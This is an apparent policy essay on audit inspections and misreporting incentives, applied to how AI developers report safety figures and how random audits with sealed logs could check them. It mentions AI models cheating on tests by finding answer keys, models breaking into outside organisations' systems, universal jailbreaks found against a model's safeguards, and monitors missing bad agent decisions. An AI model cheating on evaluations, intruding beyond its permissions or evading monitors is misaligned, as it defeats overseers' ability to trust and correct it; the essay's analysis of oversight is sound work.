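Inspectors review only parts of each audit. They see the papers the auditor kept and whatever the client has published, but have no direct access to the client's books. They might find that an auditor did too little to check the value of a client's inventory, yet be unable to tell whether the reported value was false. The inspections therefore test how well auditors work, and only indirectly whether companies report truthfully.

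### What the reports hide

Part I.A of each report presents the most serious findings about individual audits, where the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion when it gave it. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the report identifies each client by a letter and an industry, such as "Issuer A" in industrials. The PCAOB omits the industry if it could reveal who the client is.

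This anonymity protects companies that reported honestly but had a careless auditor, since investors might take a deficient audit as a sign of false accounts. But it also keeps Issuer A's shareholders from learning that the audit they relied on was inadequate. Issuer A's directors can find out, because the PCAOB lets audit firms discuss unpublished findings with the board committee that oversees the audit.

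The masking may not always work. The KPMG report describes what went wrong in each audit, including how one client accounted for its sales contracts. A competitor or former employee might recognise the company from such details.

The PCAOB also publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. The threat of publication gives the firm a reason to fix the problems, but investors may hear of them a year late or never.

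### Have inspections improved audits?

Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the share of the Big Four's inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025.

These figures can't show whether inspections caused the improvement. The PCAOB inspects every large firm each year, so there are no uninspected large firms to compare them with. It also warns that the audits it selects don't represent all of a firm's audits and that results may not be comparable between years. If inspectors chose less risky audits one year, the deficiency rate could fall even if the firm's work hadn't improved.

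Audits that inspectors did not choose by risk give a somewhat better picture. Readers can count them using the KPMG report and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), although the totals include a few audits that the special team chose.

| Inspection year | Audits not chosen by risk, KPMG and Deloitte | Number with Part I.A deficiencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 29 | 7 |
| 2024 | 31 | 1 |
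| 2025 | 32 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one from 2023 to 2024 only about one time in fifty. The samples are still too small to support strong conclusions about any one firm. Even if inspectors catch every deficiency, finding none in 12 random audits is consistent with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%.

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the latest results. The earlier trend would have led to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, but the reported rate was 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, a drop that the post calculates would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient.

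The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB and has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members since the start of the second Trump administration. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report and then ask the SEC to review the findings before publication. The board dated all four reports on the 2024 inspections the same day, but the dates of the next four were spread over nine weeks. According to a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, this may be a sign that firms had findings removed, though the post describes this as speculation about a secret process.

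The leniency theory can't easily explain the whole decline. Most of the drop in the table had happened by the 2024 inspections, and the board's reports on those date from February 2025, before its chair left that July. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are also evidence against a general softening, though they are consistent with the post's suspicion that the regulator favours the largest firms.

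Penalties have become rarer, which affects deterrence regardless of what inspectors find. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left and five afterward.

A stronger test would compare later audits of the clients whose audits inspectors drew at random with later audits of clients they didn't draw, as researchers did with Brazil's municipalities. With 12 random picks per firm each year, the test would need many years of data to detect a modest effect.

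### Plans for more random checks

The PCAOB has been considering the value of random selection for at least a decade. Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then its chairman, asked whether random selection could help show how widespread deficiencies were. The current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, raised a similar problem in a June 2026 speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. He said that inspectors draw conclusions about a firm's whole quality control system from a "non-statistical sample" of audits. He wants them to test the system more directly.

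In papers prepared for an advisory council in summer 2026, PCAOB staff gave an illustration in which inspectors would review 10 to 25 random audits a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, along with some audits chosen by risk. If inspectors found no deficiencies in 60 random audits, they could be fairly confident that the true deficiency rate was below 5%, again assuming that they miss nothing. But the staff also asked whether selection should be mainly random or mainly risk-based. PCAOB (2026) posted the papers in August and stressed that the board had not adopted them.

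The staff also suggest replacing Parts I.A to I.C with a scale that separates audit failures from less serious problems. Some findings that are now Part I.A deficiencies would no longer be in the most serious category, so a drop in serious findings after the change might reflect only the new definitions.

Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Because these assessments are self-reported, a firm could rate a client as safe to keep inspectors away from a careless audit. Random selection would limit this, because inspectors could still pick the audit of a client rated safe.

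### Naming the people responsible

Since 2017, US audit firms have had to disclose the name of the partner who leads each audit. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2017) models how this might affect partners' behaviour. A named partner has more reason to resist a client who wants a favourable audit, because a bad audit will damage that partner's own reputation. But the other partners have less reason to report a colleague who gives in.

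Suppose one of a firm's two partners leads a bad audit, which will cost the firm 10 in future fees unless the other partner reports the lead partner. If investors don't know who led the audit, each partner stands to lose 5, so the other partner will report the lead partner even if the time and ill will involved are equivalent to losing 2. If investors do know, the lead partner bears nearly all of the loss, and the other partner does better by staying silent. Basu and Shekhar suggest more outside monitoring or giving the partner who reports a colleague the money from that colleague's penalty. Their model doesn't show whether naming partners improves audits overall.

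A laboratory experiment with 85 students tested anonymity in random audits of employees. Participants reported a project's earnings and received half of what they reported. If the project had earned 200 euro cents, an honest report paid 100 and the maximum report, 300, paid 150. The chance of an audit was 20%, though participants knew only that it was low. Even if anyone caught lost the whole payment, reporting the maximum would have paid 120 on average.

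Participants misreported less when the audit identified them and they had to face the auditor than when they stayed anonymous. Anonymous participants misreported less when they could learn little about how the audit worked, which narrowed the gap between them and the identified participants. The experimenters never announced whether an audit had exposed a lie, so public shame can't explain the results. The experimenters expected people to feel worse about lying if they might have to face an auditor.

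The participants were students playing for small sums, so companies may react differently. Still, the result supports hiding names only from the public, as the PCAOB does. Its inspectors know the client and interview the staff who did the audit. A regulator still has to announce its audit rate, but it could keep secret what its auditors will examine.

### When attention makes lying pay

Publishing accounts under a company's name lets investors, analysts and journalists look for errors. Samuels, Taylor and Verrecchia (2021), in *The economics of misreporting and the role of public scrutiny*, argue that misreporting can at first increase as more people read a company's accounts. Public scrutiny makes a lie more likely to be discovered, but it also leads investors to put more weight on reported earnings when they value the company, so a false profit raises the share price by more.

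An invented example shows how the two effects can combine. The penalty for a detected lie is 9, and the last column uses the same calculation as the honesty condition.

| Public scrutiny | Gain from an undetected lie | Chance of detection | Average return from lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 1 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 6 | 10% | 4.5 |
| High | 8 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Very high | 9 | 60% | −1.8 |

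When hardly anyone reads the accounts, a company gains little by falsifying them. At moderate scrutiny, investors rely on the figures but seldom catch a false one, so the incentive to falsify them is strongest. As scrutiny increases further, the risk of detection grows faster than the reward.

Samuels and colleagues looked for this pattern in company data by comparing scrutiny with later misreporting. Misreporting rose and then fell as scrutiny increased, and the result held across several measures of both and several research designs. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but less certain evidence of its cause, because companies that attract attention also differ in other ways. Any measure that counts only exposed misreporting could also rise simply because more people were looking for it.

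The same could happen with Alder's accident rate. If insurers began using the published table to set prices before anyone had a good way to check it, Alder would gain more from falsely reporting a 4, with only slightly more risk of being caught. The regulator would need to increase audits when the figures became influential, without waiting for a scandal.

### When there are too many lies to investigate

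The chance of an audit can also depend on how many other companies are lying. Petacchi and Nagar (2014), in *A Model of Aggregate Reporting Quality*, study a regulator that can carry out only a fixed number of investigations. In their example, 150 companies are each worth 1 and 850 are worth nothing, but a worthless company can claim to be worth 1. The regulator investigates 100 of the companies that report 1, chosen at random, and always discovers their true value.

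If H companies are really worth 1, M others lie and the regulator makes K investigations, each liar's chance of getting caught is

r = K/(H + M)

Investors know how common lying is, so they discount the price of every company that reports 1 and hasn't been caught:

P = H/(H + M − rM)

If F is the penalty relative to the manager's stake in the share price, the average return from lying is

(1 − r)P − rF

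With a penalty of 1, the results are:

| Companies lying | Chance of catching each liar | Price after a report of 1 | Average return from lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 67% | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 80 | 43% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 200 | 29% | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 850 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

If every other company is honest, a company that lies has a 67% chance of getting caught, so it stays honest. If all 850 worthless companies lie, the chance is only 10%, and each does better by continuing to lie. The same regulator with the same budget can therefore face either an honest market or a dishonest one. In the dishonest market, investors' scepticism reduces the reward for lying, but lying is still more profitable than honesty. That scepticism also lowers the price of a company worth 1 to only 0.16.

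Sound companies can sometimes escape this discount by doing something costly to prove their worth, such as paying dividends that worthless companies can't afford. Petacchi and Nagar find that this makes the dishonest outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The honest outcome is possible here because the regulator investigates only companies that report 1. If it drew its 100 investigations from all 1,000 companies, a lying company would have a 10% chance of being caught, however few companies lied. The first company to lie in an honest market would then gain 0.8 on average, so the market would not stay honest. Targeting good reports makes a small number of investigations much more effective, as long as few companies lie.

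A temporary crackdown could have a lasting effect in this model. With 150 investigations, no worthless company would gain by lying, even if all 850 had been doing it. Once they reported honestly, the regulator could return to 100 investigations without giving any single company a reason to start lying again. The model is theoretical and can't predict how quickly companies would change their behaviour.

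The effects of budget cuts could be equally misleading. In an honest market, the regulator could reduce its investigations from 100 to 80 and see no increase in lying. But a further cut to 70 would make lying profitable for every worthless company, even if all the others were still honest.

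## What AI developers report about safety and who checks it

Companies that sell shares have to publish accounts in a standard form, and inspectors check some of the audits. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which safety figures to publish and how to calculate them. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that they don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Their figures would therefore be harder to inspect than Alder's, because an inspector visiting Alder would know what counts as an accident.

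Most of these figures come from frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| What developers report | Who receives it | Is the developer's name attached? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | The public, and sometimes government or private testers | Yes |
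| Safeguard tests, such as how easily users can get around a model's refusals | The public, and some outside testers | Yes |
| Serious incidents | A California state office, in confidence | Yes, but not in the totals that the office will release |
| Internal use of AI, such as how much research AI agents do | The public, in company reports, and California, in confidential summaries | Yes |

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its internal use of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives some from August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. The agents made more than a billion decisions in research and engineering that month, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

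That comes to more than 21,000 blocked decisions. The figure excludes any bad decisions the monitor missed, just as OSHA's figure for the accuracy of injury records excluded what inspectors missed. If every block was justified and the monitor caught half of what it should have, another 21,000 bad decisions went through.

### One model with three scores

Developers and testers often have several defensible ways to calculate a result. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models without payment, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This estimate, called the model's time horizon, can depend on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats.

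How a tester scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails four times, and twice gets the right result by finding the answer key. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If the tester drops the two cheating runs, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is above 20 hours.

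A developer that published only the lowest figure would be reporting a correct number, and could argue that a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task. But the lowest figure may understate the danger of a model that is good at cheating. An auditor would find it hard to call the choice selective unless the developer had committed to a scoring rule before the test.

### A disputed threshold

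METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has set a threshold at which its AI would let it make two years of progress in one. By that point, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

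METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR were looking at much the same numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

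An assessment that METR published alongside this review shows how much room there is for judgement. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could have been well below or above a threshold of 2.

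It also matters whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it. If the total pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. A developer could therefore report a pace above or below the threshold, depending on which measure it used, without making up any data.

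### Weak tests, omissions and lies

Nothing in this dispute shows that Anthropic reported a figure it knew to be false. A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement may have been correct. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Leaving out the doubts in the private version could have misled readers, but selective reporting counts as misreporting only if the reporter does it knowingly. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which it would have had reason to withhold if it were trying to hide those doubts.

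Weak testing can produce a reassuring result without any dishonesty. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. An auditor who only compared the published percentages with the survey forms would have missed these problems.

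Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. A blog post on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company also revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Its earlier reports were mistaken on this point but not dishonest, because the company hadn't noticed the gap.

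Outsiders sometimes can't verify a claim because they aren't allowed to repeat the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had organised confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks.

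AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's claim may well be true, but it covers only jailbreaks already found and verified. AISI's first test had shown that a skilled team could find a new one within a day.

### What honesty costs a developer

A low danger score can help a developer release a product sooner. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to media reports summarised in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). Officials were to approve customers one at a time, and OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. If a lower score on a cyber test could have avoided the delay, understating the score would have gained OpenAI about two weeks of sales of a leading model.

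Developers can also benefit from high scores. When METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome such a figure, while a regulator may see it as a reason to intervene. Developers who want to send a signal may therefore report a higher or lower figure, depending on which audience they care about more.

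Developers have less incentive to report incidents. An honest report can lead to a penalty, an investigation or bad publicity, and disclosing a serious failure doesn't attract customers. Developers also have some freedom in how they explain an incident. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The events are the same under either explanation, but a misconfiguration sounds much easier to fix than misaligned goals.

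The influence motive arises when governments use developers' figures to write rules. Hashim cites a report that the White House delayed GPT-5.6 partly to finish its own framework for testing models. If officials based a cut-off on the average score of five developers, each developer's score would make up a fifth of that average, compared with a twentieth in Alder's industry.

### California's incident reports

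California's SB 53 comes closest to the anonymous partial disclosure discussed in earlier sections. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services under their own names, and the public will see only anonymous totals.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

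The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody gets hurt, the developer may have to report the break-in only when it decides that the agent's behaviour meets the deception condition.

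The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that seldom looks for incidents will have few to report. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifiers, although SB 53 would not necessarily have required it to report the gap.

The office must review the reports that developers send, and may review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the office to send this report to the Legislature and the Governor. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

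Anonymous totals should weaken the signalling motive, but with so few frontier developers, readers may easily guess which ones reported incidents. If the annual report counted one loss-of-control incident and newspapers had covered one that year, readers would match the two, much as news coverage made it possible to identify Governor Weld's hospital record. Developers could also subtract their own incidents from the total. If the total were three, a company that had reported two would know that a competitor had reported the third.

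Even with published totals, developers still have a motive to influence lawmakers by underreporting incidents. A legislature that reads about two incidents may see less need for new rules than one that reads about ten, so every developer benefits when any of them stays silent. The totals could also be too low if several developers had incidents at once and reviews fell behind, because that year's report would leave out the cases the office hadn't reviewed.

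Developers also still have reason to fear the state, since the office knows who sent each report and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But if hiding an incident saves a developer $20 million in lost business, the honesty condition requires a 95% chance of detection even at the maximum penalty. Bad publicity would add to the penalty, but the fine alone is far too small to deter such a lie.

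The reporting section of SB 53 does not provide for searching developers' records for unreported incidents, although a state could add random checks. For now, the chance of detecting these incidents depends mainly on employees, who have a separate legal route for reporting dangers, and on outsiders who notice the harm. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it also means that the state would need to show more than a wrong figure to prove a violation.

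### Other laws and promises

Other governments have added duties of their own, but few of them involve routine checks yet. This was the position in December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Incident reports, published safety plans and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
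| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Audits |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Nothing until it passes |

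The EU's powers are the strongest of those already in force. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, on grounds that include supplying misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion. If the company expected the maximum fine, a lie worth $20 million would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 1.6%. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

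The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no legal penalty for breaking it. A company could meet its requirement for an outside auditor by choosing a lenient one. In Gujarat, plants that chose and paid their own auditors also met the formal requirement, but most of the reports were worthless.

A federal law could remove some of the state duties. Anthropic drafted its own variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked. thezvi calls the draft stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it was clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own. The state's annual totals might then omit incidents that developers reported only to a federal agency.

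### What companies could withhold from METR's readers

Most detailed checks still depend on agreements between developers and the people who examine them, and the terms determine what the public learns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then wrote one public report covering all four.

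The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes. It considers this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information. Readers who see four names can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew, though there is no evidence that one did. If eight companies took part and the two with serious problems left after seeing their private reports, the public would read only about the six without serious problems. Alder similarly reported only two of its three plants.

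A silent exit, unlike a random draw, lets the company see the findings before deciding whether to keep them unpublished. METR could prevent this by publishing the list of participants before the work starts, though some companies might then refuse to join.

Companies in the pilot could also redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers.

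METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR takes no fee, but developers give it access to models and free use of them, and it can't do this work without their cooperation. If METR were paid from a central pool, as in Gujarat, it would still depend on developers for access.

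METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026. Its website lists a second exercise, from August to October, which appears to be the study of research speed at Anthropic, a much deeper look at one company. METR does not seem to have published a second report on all four companies by December.

The Anthropic study had many more redactions, but clearer rules about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

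Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, though it doesn't apply to accident rates, because nobody can use Alder's figure to cause more accidents. But it only weighs against telling the public and competitors. A regulator could read the full report of about 100 pages in confidence, as it does with the names of firms.

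*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. Even when a developer doesn't use it, the right to block publication makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers see only the reviews that weren't blocked.

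### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same and to give the evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The two companies have since done this differently.

At Anthropic, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest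 tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

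Apollo's terms show how a rule about sources can limit an audit. A team of six will spend four months studying, among other things, whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developer's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had dropped a worrying test, Apollo would need a record of the test or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

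Both companies chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. Anthropic also has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report by the time it came out.

### How much an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a company's report to searching its systems for signs of deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

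| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice in January 2026, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a review of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
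| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |

The levels correspond roughly to the detection rate, d. An AAL-1 audit might reliably find an arithmetic mistake in a test the company handed over, but could easily miss a test the company hid. For a deliberate omission, d could therefore be close to zero even if the auditor is excellent. METR's new access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, although its agreement came after the paper.

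Even rigorous audits can't yet rule out deception, so auditing every developer every year at AAL-1 might deter careless reporting but do little about a determined liar. Cost is less of a reason to leave anyone out when there are five frontier developers than when there are thousands of taxpayers, so improving d may be worth more than adjusting the audit probability.

Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Google has also called for government-overseen audits of frontier models, according to Hashim. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments and would probably get more work under the proposal. That is a reason to examine the recommendations closely, though these employees also know best what assessors cannot learn with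 their current access.

AI audits also go out of date faster than financial ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models. They recommend that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

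## A random audit and disclosure scheme for AI safety measurements

Regulators could combine sealed records, random audits and partial publication to check the safety figures that AI developers report. The scheme below is extrapolated from evidence in other fields. It isn't in force anywhere, and no study seems to have tested the whole combination.

Several parts of the scheme come from published proposals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors at their second assurance level, AAL-2, repeat a sample of a developer's internal tests. For the highest levels, they suggest drawing logs at random to catch developers that disclose selectively. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random checks of whether an AI company is running the model its customers pay for.

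### What to sample

There are only about five frontier developers. If a regulator audited one at random each year, each would have an 80% chance of not being audited that year. It makes more sense to audit every developer and sample the records inside each one.

This scheme suits records of test runs and records of incidents. A test run is one attempt by a model at one task, with a transcript of what the model did and a score. One evaluation can include thousands of runs. An incident record describes something that went wrong outside a test, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission.

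### From registered plan to penalty

Suppose a developer called Birch wants to measure how often its new model breaks into a simulated company network. Birch has promised stronger safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 20% of runs.

Before testing, Birch registers a plan with the regulator. The plan lists the tasks, the number of runs, the model version and the scoring rule, including how to score runs in which the model cheats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls such registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and finds that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also proposes that developers register the smallest failure rate the test should be able to detect, and what result would change their decision.

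The plan should cover the model both with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone gets around the refusals, and a score measured without safeguards doesn't show what ordinary users can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely test both versions.

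Birch then runs the tests and seals the log with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. Comparing strings therefore shows whether the log has been edited since it was sealed.

Birch hashes each record together with a random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess about a short record by hashing the guess. It then hashes the resulting strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single string covers the whole log. For 10,000 records this takes 14 rounds. Birch publishes the final string. To prove later that a record was in the log, it only has to show that record, its random number and 14 other strings.

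Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents, and its maker must be unable to pass off different contents as the original ones later. Birch should commit to the model in the same way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that this stops a company from passing an audit with one model and then using another. If testing lasts for months, Birch can add records to a log that only grows. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for AI reviews of grant applications, because anyone can detect a later deletion.

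Birch can still write a false score in the log, but sealing prevents it from quietly correcting that score once it learns which records the auditor wants. The draw therefore has to come after the sealing. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, uses the same order.

The random numbers for the draw should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held the day after Birch seals its log. Anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that the auditor picked the right records. If the draw depended on the log's fingerprint instead, Birch could change one of its own random numbers, calculate a new fingerprint and repeat this until the draw missed every false record. With 200 false records among 10,000 and 150 checks, that would take about 21 attempts on average, or a few seconds of computing.

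Two parties can also produce a random number together. Each seals a number, then both open them and add them up, so neither can choose the total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers for a data centre's operator and its inspector, who don't trust each other. A public lottery has the advantage that outsiders can check the result too.

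The auditor receives the selected records under Birch's name and checks whether each score matches its transcript and whether the declared model produced that transcript. If Birch can't supply a record, the auditor treats it as altered, because Birch could otherwise discard false records to avoid detection. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

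Next, the regulator draws a separate random sample of records from all the developers' logs and publishes it without names. It also publishes each model's overall result under the developer's name. If the auditor has confirmed that Birch altered any runs, Birch pays a fine and the regulator corrects the score. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a similar penalty for developers that fail to delete personal data from their models. A developer that fails the audit pays a fine and also has to delete the data, so it loses whatever it gained by keeping it.

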